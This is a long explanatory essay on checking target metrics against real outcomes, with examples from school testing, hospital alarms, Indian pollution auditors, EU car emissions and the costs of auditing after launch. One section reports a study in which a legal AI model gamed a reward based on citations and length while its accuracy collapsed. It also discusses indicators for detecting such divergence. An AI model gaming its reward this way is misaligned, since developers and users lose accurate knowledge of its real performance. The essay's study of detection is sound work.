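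These figures show how weak the 2002 committee's rule was. A state with no true change on NAEP would show some growth half the time, which would count as confirming the state's own results. A state with a true gain of 0.04 would show a fall about one time in five.

State tests cover nearly every pupil and have little sampling error, but placing different years' results on the same scale introduces linking error. The main source is probably the limited set of questions that agencies repeat from year to year. States don't publish the size of this error, so reardon and colleagues estimated it. Within each state and subject, they measured how widely changes in state test scores varied between grades, then subtracted the real variation between grades, which they estimated from NAEP. This left a linking-error variance of roughly 0.003 to 0.004.

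The estimate affects how closely the two tests seem to agree:

correlation = covariance of true changes / √(true NAEP variance × true state-test variance)

The larger the linking error, the less of the variation on state tests is real, so the denominator of the correlation shrinks and the correlation rises. With no linking error, the correlation since 2015 is 0.58 and the reliability of state tests is 0.99. With a linking-error variance of 0.003, the correlation is 0.74 and the reliability is 0.61. With a variance of 0.004, they are 0.83 and 0.49. The paper therefore puts the correlation between 0.74 and 0.83, a narrower range than the 0.6 to 0.9 in the May version by reardon and colleagues.

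Even the narrower range depends on real differences between grades being similar on state tests and NAEP. If schools coached some grades harder than others, the method would treat the resulting differences in state scores as linking error, and the two tests would seem to agree more closely than they do.

The average discrepancy doesn't depend on linking error. State tests improved by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP every two years. Since 2015, state test scores have risen by an average of 0.029 every two years while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.018, so the confirmed share (the NAEP change divided by the state change) is about −0.6. The state tests would fail any reasonable minimum for that share, although their scores have hardly changed.

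A discrepancy averaged over hundreds of comparisons is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove scores are inflated. Pupils may have learned more of what their own state teaches, as Ho argued about the earlier figures. Changes on state tests also vary more between states than changes on NAEP do, and linking error can't fully explain the difference. This could mean states differ in how much they inflate scores, or in how well they teach their own curriculum. reardon and colleagues therefore describe the 0.05 discrepancy without claiming to know its cause.

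In a single state, the discrepancy is also hard to distinguish from noise. Given the combination of NAEP's error and the estimated linking error, a two-year discrepancy would have to reach about 0.15 standard deviations to be clearly larger than chance would produce.

### Reviewing large discrepancies blind

reardon and colleagues also used 0.15 as a limit for finding state tests that had changed without their noticing. They looked up the documentation for every discrepancy above it. Someone who knows that a result looks odd may search harder for an explanation, so they mixed in placebo cases with discrepancies below 0.05 and examined all the documents without knowing which cases were which. They found a small number of real changes to tests, all in the cases with large discrepancies.

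This sensible precaution takes little work, and other auditors could copy it. The reviewers found no changes in the placebo cases, which suggests that they weren't finding problems wherever they looked. However, the check could not catch a changed test that produced a discrepancy between 0.05 and 0.15, because nobody reviewed those cases.

### Combining the two tests

A noisy audit measure can become more accurate when an analyst combines it with the metric. reardon and colleagues compare five ways of estimating a state's true change on NAEP:

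| Estimate | Typical error since 2015 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| NAEP change alone | 0.047 |
| State-test change, taken at face value | 0.087 |
| State-test change minus the average discrepancy | 0.074 |
| State-test change, shrunk towards the average | 0.033 |
| Both tests, shrunk towards the average | 0.027 |

Shrinking means counting only part of a result's difference from the average. When only the state test is available, that part is about a quarter. Suppose a state's own test shows a gain of 0.129, which is 0.10 above the average state-test gain. The estimated NAEP change is 0.026 above NAEP's average of −0.018, or a gain of 0.008.

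This works less well in years that the analyst didn't use to fit the model. For 2022 to 2024, predictions from state tests alone had a typical error of 0.030. For 2017 to 2019, it was 0.057, worse than the 0.043 for NAEP itself.

The combined estimate is useful for measuring how much pupils have improved, but it is less suitable for an outcome audit because it includes the metric under suspicion. If one state started coaching much harder, its inflated scores would raise the combined estimate too. An auditor should look at the two tests separately before combining them.

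### Indicators of divergence during training

AI developers can compare a metric with the outcome thousands of times in one training run. *Better Call Reward*, the study in which a legal model's accuracy collapsed, compares a reward that counted citations, legal terms and length with a measure of the true result. That measure gave one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for no answer.

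The rolling correlation measures how closely the reward and the true score move together over a window of 128. It should be close to one when the reward is a good guide and drift towards zero when it isn't. The regret gap measures how much reward the model has gained without a matching improvement in the true score:

regret gap = rise in reward − α × rise in true score

Here α is the rate at which the reward and the true score moved together during warm-up, the first 10% of training. Both rises are measured from the start of training.

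The correlation stayed near zero throughout training and ended at −0.020. The regret gap rose unevenly and ended at 1.097, so the model had gained about 1.1 units of reward without the improvement the formula predicted. Both indicators correctly suggest that the reward was a poor guide. But a correlation that is near zero from the start can't show when things went wrong, and in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, the correlation can fall to zero while the outcome is still improving.

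The warm-up is a more serious problem because the formula treats it as a period of normal behaviour, in which reward and true score move together. Training lasted 476 steps, so the warm-up covered roughly the first 48. On 84 test questions, the model's accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the reward rose.

In an extreme case, this could hide the whole problem. Suppose the reward rises by 1 during the warm-up while the true score falls by 0.1, so that α is −10. If the reward has later risen by 2 and the true score has fallen by 0.2, the regret gap is 2 − 2 = 0, because α was set while the true score was already falling. A developer could avoid this by setting α before training, using answers of known quality.

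The true score also showed little of the collapse, falling by only 0.07. On the 320 main test questions, the model originally got 50% right and 40% wrong, for an average score of 0.10. After training, it got about 7% right and 4% wrong and gave no usable answer to the rest, for an average of 0.03. Plotting accuracy directly would have given a clearer warning.

The study used one model and one training run, so it can't show how often a healthy run would produce a regret gap of 1.1. Developers would need that false-alarm rate before they could use the indicator to stop training.

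### A cheap alarm, then an investigation

An organisation can use a sensitive, easily applied rule to decide when to look more closely, and require better evidence before it changes a product or penalises anyone. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals, works roughly this way. When the Imperial team sends an alert, the Commission can ask the trust to investigate.

*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) followed 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator pursued 154 of them. In 106 (69%) of those, the trusts found care they could improve, and in 38 (25%) they thought failings might have affected patients. In another 22, the only problem was how staff had coded patients' records. Penalising a trust on the alert alone would therefore often have been unfair.

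The 69% doesn't show that the alarm picked the right hospitals, because a close look at patients' notes might find something to improve almost anywhere. Placebo cases would help here too. If reviewers also examined notes from trusts without alerts, and didn't know which trusts had alerts, the difference between the two groups would show how useful the alarm was.

The process was also slow. The team took a median of 15 weeks to send a letter after deaths crossed the limit, and investigations that included a review of patients' notes took a median of about a year.

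An alarm tends to go off when results are unusually bad, so the next results are likely to be better even if nobody does anything. Cecil and colleagues found an average of 3.8 deaths a month in the affected group in the three months up to an alarm, compared with 2.0 expected. In the next three months the average was 2.5, compared with 1.9 expected. Most of the excess had disappeared by about the time the letters arrived. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves, but part of the fall was probably regression to the mean.

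The support company should therefore estimate the size of the problem from new interviews, not from the ones that set off its alarm. It could run the cumulative-sum rule on 400 interviews a month, with k and h fixed in advance, and use an alarm only to start an investigation. It would then interview about 1,320 new customers and compare the result with the 5-point gain it needs to keep the new version. It would also check whether the interviewers, their questions or the response rate had changed.

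Finally, someone should read conversations from before and after the tuning, without knowing which are which, to find the cause. In the legal study, the reward encouraged long answers, but the model could write at most 256 tokens (pieces of text). Its answers grew until they reached that limit, and the required "yes" or "no" came last, so much of the collapse may have been answers that were cut off. Neither indicator could have shown this, but a reader would probably have noticed it after a few answers. The developers could then have asked for the "yes" or "no" first.

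## Who measures, and who must act on the result?

Even with a good audit measure and a sensible threshold, an organisation can learn nothing if its auditor has a reason to report good news. It can also learn the truth and fail to act on it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make auditors more honest. Europe's check on car emissions shows how slowly a regulator can act on a widely known gap.

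### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to commission an environmental audit every year. Normally each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the factory's air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can fine or close a factory that breaks the limits, so an auditor who reports high readings may lose the client.

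Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories, mostly in textiles, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a two-year scheme and assigned each one an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges, which never audited these factories, visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

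Factories outside the scheme reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many of their auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories without warning the auditors. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants together.

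| | Factories that chose their own auditor | Factories in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Outside the scheme, 73% of auditors' readings for dust from boiler chimneys were just below the limit, between three quarters of it and the limit itself. Only 19% of the colleges' readings were in that range, and 59% were above the limit. When auditors reported false readings, they seem to have chosen numbers that were legal but not suspiciously good. Some of this continued in the scheme, where 39% of auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

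In the second year, 15 audit firms worked both inside and outside the scheme. These firms reported higher pollution inside the scheme than outside it, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Factories in the scheme were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those outside it, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Someone who read only the auditors' reports would have concluded the opposite, because reported pollution was higher in the scheme.

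The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without repeat checks could leave auditors free to take bribes, and repeat checks might do little if a reputation for leniency still won clients. The researchers also have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

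The reduction in pollution probably also depended on the regulator's willingness to punish factories, without which more honest reports might have changed little. The regulator had mostly treated audit reports as a formality because it didn't believe them, but it did punish violations that it could prove. In the year before the study, it cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories.

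### Laboratory values for European cars

The European Union (EU) has limited the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each carmaker's new cars under a law adopted in 2009. A car's official emissions come from a laboratory test done before the car goes on sale, so the laboratory value is the target metric. Fuel use on the road is the audit measure, because the amount of fuel burned determines the amount of CO₂ emitted. Researchers usually express the gap between the two values as the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official value.

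The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the gap between cars' official and on-road CO2 emissions for years. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that the gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016. Between 2009 and 2020, average official emissions fell by 26% but on-road emissions fell by only 12%, so just under half of the official reduction was confirmed on the road.

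The limits can't explain the whole gap. An earlier report in the same series, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024), put emissions from cars built in 2009 at 172 grams per kilometre on the road and 146 in the laboratory, so the gap was already about 18% when the EU adopted the limits. Carmakers may have had other reasons to want low values, since they advertise fuel economy and some countries tax cars by their official emissions.

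From September 2017 the EU phased in a more realistic test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). For cars registered in 2018, the gap was about 30% under the old test and 8% under the new one. Dornoff and colleagues found that the gap under the new test had grown to 14% by 2022. The 2026 report, which processed the data differently, gives 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023 and suggests that the gap stabilised in 2024.

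### Fuel meters in new cars

These early comparisons relied mainly on Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their fuel and mileage. The carmakers' association ACEA objected that such data were "not fully representative", as e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports. ACEA said that on-board fuel meters were the only official source and had not yet produced enough data to establish trends.

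The EU has required these meters in new combustion and hybrid cars since 2021. Each one records the car's lifetime fuel consumption and distance. Carmakers collect the readings wirelessly or at dealers' workshops, and since May 2023 EU countries have also had to collect them at roadworthiness tests. According to the European Environment Agency's dataset description, *Real-world emissions from cars and vans*, carmakers and countries submit their readings by 1 April each year. Acting for the European Commission, the EU's executive, the agency checks the readings, links them to the laboratory results and calculates the gap for each carmaker.

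The carmakers therefore build the meters and collect much of the data, much as Gujarat's factories chose their own auditors. They must show that a meter is accurate before they can sell the car, and ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) warns that reliable results depend on that accuracy. But the EEA publishes anonymised data on individual cars, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. The Commission's Joint Research Centre analysed 7.7 million cars in *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, and Díaz and colleagues say their results for combustion cars broadly match the centre's.

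Díaz and colleagues analysed meter data from about 7.8 million cars. Their main results are below, with ordinary hybrids counted as combustion cars.

| Year of registration | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for combustion cars | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Gap for plug-in hybrids | 265% | 323% | 401% |
| Combustion cars with usable data | 41% | 32% | 13% |
| Plug-in hybrids with usable data | 54% | 38% | 16% |

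Coverage is lower for newer cars because they have made fewer workshop visits, not because carmakers have stopped reporting. In the European Commission's first report on the meters, only 10.6% of cars registered in 2021 had provided data. Low coverage can distort a trend because the first readings may come disproportionately from expensive models that transmit them wirelessly. A simple average for combustion cars would show the gap rising from about 18.5% to between 22% and 23%. Díaz and colleagues weighted each model by the number sold, which reduced the 2023 figure to 19%. Under EU rules, new models must transmit their readings wirelessly from 29 November 2026, so their data should arrive sooner.

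ACEA was right that the drivers' records were unrepresentative, but the meters showed a gap five to seven points wider than the records did. This is probably because most of the website's users drive their own cars, while company cars, which usually have larger gaps, make up about 60% of new registrations. Both sources showed the gap widening by about 1.5 points between 2021 and 2023, so the drivers' records were a reasonable guide to the trend.

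Across all new cars, official emissions fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, from 147 to 106 grams per kilometre, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15%. Electric cars accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the road. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and estimated emissions on the road by only 1%, so the fall on the road was about one sixteenth of the official one.

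This last figure is probably too low, because Díaz and colleagues had to estimate 2018 emissions from drivers' records but used meters from 2021 onwards. If drivers' records understated the 2018 gap by as much as they did later, real emissions without zero-emission cars fell by roughly 5% or 6%, and the confirmed share would be about one third, which is still poor.

### Five times the official value, or 4.6 times?

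A gap of 401% means that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value. But another ICCT analysis, described in Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*, gives 4.6 times for the same year, based on average emissions of 134 grams per kilometre on the road and 29 in the laboratory.

The likely reason is that the two analyses average differently. The June report calculated a gap for each car and then averaged the gaps, which gives more influence to cars with very low official values. The 4.6 comes from dividing average road emissions by the average official value. Suppose one car has an official value of 20 and emits 140 on the road, and another has an official value of 40 and emits 130. The first emits 7 times its official value and the second 3.25 times, so the average gap is 5.1. Dividing their combined road emissions of 270 by their combined official value of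 60 gives 4.5.

Averaging the gaps shows how misleading the official value is for a typical buyer. For total emissions, the ratio of the averages is better. An auditor has to choose one method and keep to it, because switching could make the gap appear to change.

In September 2026 the EEA (2026) published the data collected in 2024. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed about 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. TecnoAndroid's *PHEV, emissioni reali sei volte più alte dei test in UE* reports that they emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official figure of 24. T&E's figures for 2023 were 138 and 28. The official value improved by 4 grams while real emissions worsened by 7, which gives a confirmed share of −1.75. Combining T&E's analysis with the ICCT's would mismeasure the change, because the ICCT's on-road figure for 2023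 is 134, not 138.

Plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less on the road than conventional cars, which averaged 169 grams. A buyer would expect a far larger difference from the official values.

### The assumed share of electric driving

A plug-in hybrid runs mainly on its battery until the charge runs low, then mainly on its engine. The official value combines the two:

official value = u × E₁ + (1 − u) × E₂

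Here u, the utility factor, is the share of the distance that regulators assume the car drives mainly on its battery. E₁ is the car's emissions per kilometre during that driving, and E₂ is its emissions per kilometre once the charge has run low. Regulators set u according to the car's electric range.

According to Techno-Science, the assumed share of distance driven on the battery was about 80% for the cars in the ICCT's analysis, while the real share was close to 20%. Suppose a car emits nothing while it uses its battery and 150 grams per kilometre afterwards. With an assumed share of 80%, its official value is 30 grams per kilometre. If its owner drives only 20% of the distance on the battery, it emits 120 grams per kilometre.

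Even that is optimistic, because the engine may start in electric mode when the car is going fast or the driver wants more power. Vaielettrico's *Transport & Environment* reports T&E's estimate that plug-in hybrids emit about 68 grams per kilometre in electric mode. Using that figure for E₁ on the road raises the calculated real emissions to 134 grams. The 150 grams is invented, but the results are close to the averages the ICCT found.

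Longer electric ranges help explain why the gap has widened. A bigger battery raises the assumed electric share, which lowers the official value. In the ICCT's data, however, the real electric share fell as range increased. Carmakers may have had good reasons to fit bigger batteries, but they get the lower official value regardless of how often owners charge their cars.

In 2025 the EU reduced the assumed share, and it planned a further reduction for 2027. The published meter data do not yet include cars registered in 2025, so they can't show how well the first correction worked. Peter Mock, who runs the ICCT's European office, told newmobility.news (2026) that official values would still be inaccurate after that correction.

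The 2027 correction seemed likely to remove most of the remaining gap. Ariadne (2025), a German research consortium, judged that it was of the right order of magnitude but might need slight further adjustments. Vaielettrico reports T&E's estimate that real emissions would still be 18% above official values after the planned corrections, which would be about the same gap as for combustion cars.

### The proposal to postpone the next correction

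A higher official value makes it harder for a carmaker to meet its limit, so the industry had an interest in stopping the 2027 correction. Car and parts manufacturers wrote to the Commission's president on 2 March 2026, calling for a "technology-neutral approach" that would combine decarbonisation with industrial resilience (*Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, 2026). By June, a preliminary draft in the European Parliament also proposed suspending future corrections.

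The correction was due to begin on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing it until 1 January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Potter (2026) in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. The postponement would apply retroactively from 29 November. The proposal was not final as of 30 November, and Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* reports that both the member states and the Parliament can object.

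The Commission says the delay would give carmakers temporary flexibility to invest in better plug-in hybrids with longer ranges. In its draft, it acknowledges a "significant difference" between emissions on the road and in the laboratory, and says it would regularly update the assumed share using real driving data from 2030. The German carmakers' association VDA welcomed the delay, saying it would support suppliers and keep plug-in hybrids attractive to buyers. T&E opposes it, pointing out that real emissions are already six times the official values.

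The ICCT's data suggest that drivers of long-range models don't charge more often, at least for cars registered between 2021 and 2023, which weakens the Commission's argument. Because the assumed share rises with range, the exemption may well cover the cars whose official values are most misleading. Later models could differ, and the meter data will eventually show whether they do.

Carmakers have a legitimate interest in stable rules, since they plan new models years ahead. But the existing rules already included the 2027 correction, and postponing it at the last moment is unfair to any company that prepared for it.

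### A duty to report and a duty to correct

The European Commission must monitor the gap and report on it every year, so carmakers can't end the measurements by refusing to pay for them. A factory in Gujarat, by contrast, could end an auditor's measurements by hiring another auditor. The Commission's duty to act on the results is much weaker than its duty to measure.

The Commission must publish a report by 31 December 2026 on a possible correction mechanism that would use meter data to adjust each carmaker's average emissions from 2030. The mechanism would cover combustion cars as well as plug-in hybrids. The law, as the EEA quotes it, requires the report to set out a method and assess whether it is feasible, so a report that found the mechanism impractical would apparently comply. In June 2026 Díaz and colleagues still listed the report among the Commission's future tasks.

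The ICCT has proposed reducing a carmaker's future limit in proportion to the growth of its gap. In a simplified example, a carmaker's limit is 100 grams and its gap was 15% in the baseline year, so the EU would expect real emissions of 115 grams. If the gap grows to 20%, a car that just meets the limit really emits 120 grams. Reducing the limit to 100 × 1.15/1.20, or about 96 grams, brings real emissions back to 115 grams. Dornoff and colleagues think the meters would allow this correction to start in 2027 instead of 2030, and would also make carmakers compensate for excess emissions from earlier years.

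The Commission monitors the gap from 2021, when plug-in hybrids already emitted more than three times their official value. A mechanism that corrected only later growth would leave that difference uncorrected permanently. By 2021 the new test had been in use for several years, and drivers' records suggest that the gap for combustion cars had grown from 8% to about 11%.

A correction is easier to agree on before anyone knows whom it will hurt. Once the results are in, the companies that stand to lose will argue against any particular remedy, just as a drug company has little reason to hurry a confirmatory trial of a product already on sale. The 2027 correction shows that an advance agreement can also fail. But because that correction would have taken effect automatically, the Commission had to propose a delay publicly and admit the size of the problem in doing so. If the correction had required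 a new decision each time, the Commission could have done nothing.

The invented support company could write similar rules before it tunes its assistant. Its finance department, which has no stake in the closure rate, could commission the customer interviews. The head of support would have to respond to each result within a month, and the company would suspend the ticket bonus if interviews confirmed less than half of the gain. These rules would give the support team a reason to care about the interviews and therefore to influence them.

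At present a low fuel-meter reading doesn't help a carmaker meet its limit, but under a correction mechanism it could spare the company a stricter one. The carmaker might respond by designing cars that use less fuel or by encouraging owners to charge them, which would be real improvements. It could also make meters that read too low, or report fewer of the cars with high consumption. Independent measurement therefore matters more once the result has consequences.

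### How much independence is enough

Repeating the Gujarat experiment with each safeguard varied separately would show which ones auditors need. A regulator could randomly decide, for each factory, whether it chooses its own auditor, whether the factory or a central fund pays the auditor, and whether colleges repeat none, 5% or 20% of the readings. Separate unannounced measurements would then show how often auditors in each group falsely reported that a factory was within the limits.

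Factories could keep choosing their auditors if repeat checks alone reduced false reports as much as the full scheme did. If false reports remained common wherever factories chose, the regulator would have to assign the auditors. The study would need at least 430 readings in each group to distinguish a false-report rate of 5% from one of 10%, and more in practice because errors at the same factory tend to occur together.

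For cars, the EEA could start with data it already receives. Carmakers and roadworthiness inspectors can read the same car's meter at different times, and the agency holds the identification numbers needed to match the readings. If a carmaker's reading showed less fuel used than an inspector had found at a lower mileage, one of the readings would have to be wrong. The agency could also compare the gap in cars that carmakers reported with the gap in cars that only inspectors reported. A much larger gap in the inspectors' cars would suggest that carmakers were leaving out bad results, although differences in age and model could also explain it.

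Neither comparison would detect a meter that reads too low, because everyone would be reading the same faulty meter. To detect this, engineers would have to borrow randomly chosen cars from owners and measure their fuel use with separate equipment. They should do this before any correction takes effect and every year afterwards. If the meters and carmakers' reports stayed accurate after money depended on them, carmakers could continue to collect the data. Otherwise, the EU would need someone else to collect the readings and approve the meters.

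## What does auditing after launch cost, and when is it worth it?

Suppose the invented support company pays $12 for each completed customer interview. The 1,320 interviews it needs to detect a five-point change then cost about $15,800 per wave. This is the easiest cost to budget, but it may not be the largest. The company also has to build the measure, wait for the results, perhaps keep some customers on the old assistant, and repair the new one if the audit finds a gap.

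### Where the money goes

Building the measure is mostly a one-off expense. Someone has to write and test the questions, train the interviewers, and link the ticket log to customers' phone numbers. This work usually costs less when designers plan for it from the start, as carmakers now do with fuel meters.

The cost of collecting each wave depends on how precise a result the company wants, and barely on how many customers it has. A random sample of 1,320 is about as precise for 5 million requests as for 50,000, so an audit costs a large company much less per customer.

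An audit after launch doesn't delay the launch, but a bad version can do harm while the company waits for the result. Suppose the company handles a million requests a year, each solved problem is worth $20 to it, and the new assistant costs an extra dollar per request. The company breaks even if the assistant solves five more problems per hundred requests. If it solves only one more, the company loses 80 cents per request, or $800,000 a year. The company would lose about $61,000 during the 14-day delay before each interview and the two weeks of interviewing, nearly four times the cost of the interviews.

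A holdout can also cost money, because some customers don't get the new version. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook keeps such a group to measure the combined long-run effect of many changes. If the support company kept a tenth of its requests on the old assistant and the new one solved eight more problems per hundred, the holdout would cost $60,000 a year. If the new one solved only one more, the holdout would save $80,000. Withholding the new version therefore costs money only when the change is a success. A holdout also doubles the number of interviews in each wave, because the company has to interview both groups.

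Some companies have accepted this cost on a large scale. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment in which Pandora divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups with different fixed levels of advertising. The group with the most advertising heard more than twice as many advertisements as the group with the least.

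Correcting a system already in use can cost more than everything else, because staff have learned to rely on it and the company may have changed its contracts and staffing to suit it.

### Preparations that are cheap only before launch

Some of what an audit needs costs little at the design stage but is hard or impossible to get later.

| Preparation | Cost before launch | What the company can do if it forgot |
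|---|---|---|
| Baseline wave | About $15,800 | Ask people to judge stored conversations from before and after the tuning, without telling them which are which |
| Untouched control group | The cost of the holdout | Move a random tenth of customers back to the old assistant, if developers kept a copy |
| Record identifiers, such as ticket and version numbers | Almost nothing | Match records by date and phone number, and lose some of them |
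| Consent to call customers and link their records | A few lines in the sign-up form | Ask customers now, and accept that those who agree may be unusual |

None of these late remedies fully replaces the measurements the company missed. Stored conversations can't show whether a printer worked two weeks later, and customers can't reliably remember a problem from last year. Customers who return to the old assistant may also keep habits they learned from the new one, such as giving up early.

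A company that starts auditing late can still use its first wave as a baseline and check whether the gap widens further. But if the support company had started after six months, it would have recorded a 15-point gap and could not have known that 7 of those points were new.

### Google's long-run advertising experiments

Google's search-advertising group found a way to measure the habits that people learn from a change. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) asked whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. Running an ordinary test for longer didn't work well because the direct effect of the change varied with the season and with other updates, and even small variations could hide the slower shift in habits.

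The test therefore ended with a period in which both groups saw the same advertisements. Suppose the group that had previously seen more advertisements then clicked on 3.8 of every hundred, and the other group on 4.0. Because both groups were seeing the same advertisements, the difference must come from what they saw before.

To avoid waiting until the end, they also showed the new version to a fresh random group each day. These people had almost always seen the old version before, so comparing them with people who had seen the new version for weeks showed how habits were changing.

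Each study usually took about three months, and Hohnhold and colleagues call them "a lot of work, expensive". They had so few results that they worried about overfitting their predictive models. The models could predict how people would react to many changes in ad quality, but reactions to page design changes were much harder to predict. Google could therefore skip only some of the long studies.

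The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business, although short-term tests might have supported showing more ads. The account comes from Google's own staff, but a company wouldn't normally make a cut that large on weak evidence.

### Half a dollar of checking for every dollar paid

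Health programmes that pay clinics by results offer some of the clearest figures on the cost of collecting data. *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* describes the usual system, in which supervisors visit every clinic each month or quarter to check its counts, and district teams visit every quarter to assess quality. An outside organisation then revisits a sample of clinics and may also trace patients to ask whether they received the treatment.

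Auditing was very expensive in one programme in Benin that paid bonuses to clinics. Between July 2013 and June 2014, the programme paid about $1.94 million in bonuses and spent about $960,000 on verification, according to *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing*. That is about 50 cents per dollar of bonus, not counting the time of district health staff. Community organisations that checked results locally received 61% of the verification money, or about 30 cents per dollar of bonus.

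Based on the household surveys, Gavi overpaid for vaccinations by about 48 cents per dollar. Verification at Benin's price would have cost slightly more than it saved, even if it had prevented all of the overpayment.

Another programme in Benin, which covered five health districts with about 1.76 million people, was cheaper. *Performance-Based Financing to Strengthen the Health System in Benin* reports that in 2016 the programme spent €107,000 on checks by peers and €29,000 on checks by groups of health-service users. This comes to about 8 euro cents per inhabitant. The two programmes report their costs differently, so we can't calculate exactly how many times cheaper this one was.

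Spending more on records wouldn't necessarily improve an outcome audit. *A results to action framework for community verification* examined a circumcision programme in Zimbabwe, where 94% of 36,877 sampled records were sufficiently complete. But interviewers spoke to only 2,010 (55%) of the 3,676 patients they were supposed to interview. The missing interviews don't show fraud, since the other patients may have moved or changed their phone numbers. A programme therefore has to budget for tracing patients as well as interviewing them.

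A programme could save money by visiting only the clinics that a trained model flags as suspicious. This is a good way to find false claims, but the programme should still visit some clinics at random. Otherwise it can't tell how common false claims are overall.

### Prediction-powered inference

The support company could reduce the number of interviews by using an AI judge's guesses about every conversation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method that uses a small measured sample to correct a model's guesses on a much larger set of cases. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general version for estimating an average, which in words is:

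estimate = λ × (average guess for customers not interviewed) + average of (true answer − λ × guess) for customers interviewed

The weight λ determines how much the judge's guesses count. Suppose λ is one, and the judge puts the share of problems the assistant solved at 80% for customers who weren't interviewed and 81% for those who were. The true share for the interviewed customers is 72%, so the judge overstated success by 9 points, and the estimate is 80 − 9 = 71%.

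With the best weight and a very large number of conversations, the number of interviews needed is:

1,320 × (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's guesses and the true answers for individual customers. The costs below exclude running the judge.

| Correlation | Interviews per wave | Cost per wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,320 | $15,840 |
| 0.3 | 1,201 | $14,400 |
| 0.6 | 845 | $10,100 |
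| 0.8 | 475 | $5,700 |

A judge's scores have to track the true results fairly well before it saves many interviews. Quinn and colleagues tested a judge on simulated customer service. With general instructions, its scores had a correlation of about 0.03 with the true results, which would save the company about one interview. With improved instructions, the correlation was about 0.09, which would save 11.

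The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge gets worse, because each wave of interviews measures the judge's error again. Suppose tuning makes the assistant sound more confident, and the judge's figure for everyone rises to 90%. If only 71% of problems are really solved, the interviews will show that the judge overstates by about 19 points on average, and subtracting that gives 71% again. But if the correlation has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3, the company needs 1,201 interviews to keep the same precision. With only 845, its margin of error would be about 19% wider.

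*PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method, which sets the weight λ to one, can give wider intervals than the measured sample alone when the guesses are poor. It proposes choosing λ from the data instead. If the guesses vary as much as the true answers, setting λ to one helps only when the correlation between them is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.6, the company would need 1,056 interviews with λ at one, compared with 845 with a well-chosen λ. As the guesses become useless, a well-chosen λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the interviews alone.

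The method requires a random sample from the same population as the other conversations. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds that the judge must be independent of the data used for the estimate, so developers can't train it on the interviews they later use to correct it. The method also can't correct for refusals. If annoyed customers decline interviews, the company can measure the judge's errors only for customers who agree to talk.

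### The sepsis model that hospitals installed first and tested later

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

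Andrew Wong and other researchers published an outside test of the Epic sepsis model in 2021. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* summarises earlier research on admitted patients, which found that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its positive predictions were correct.

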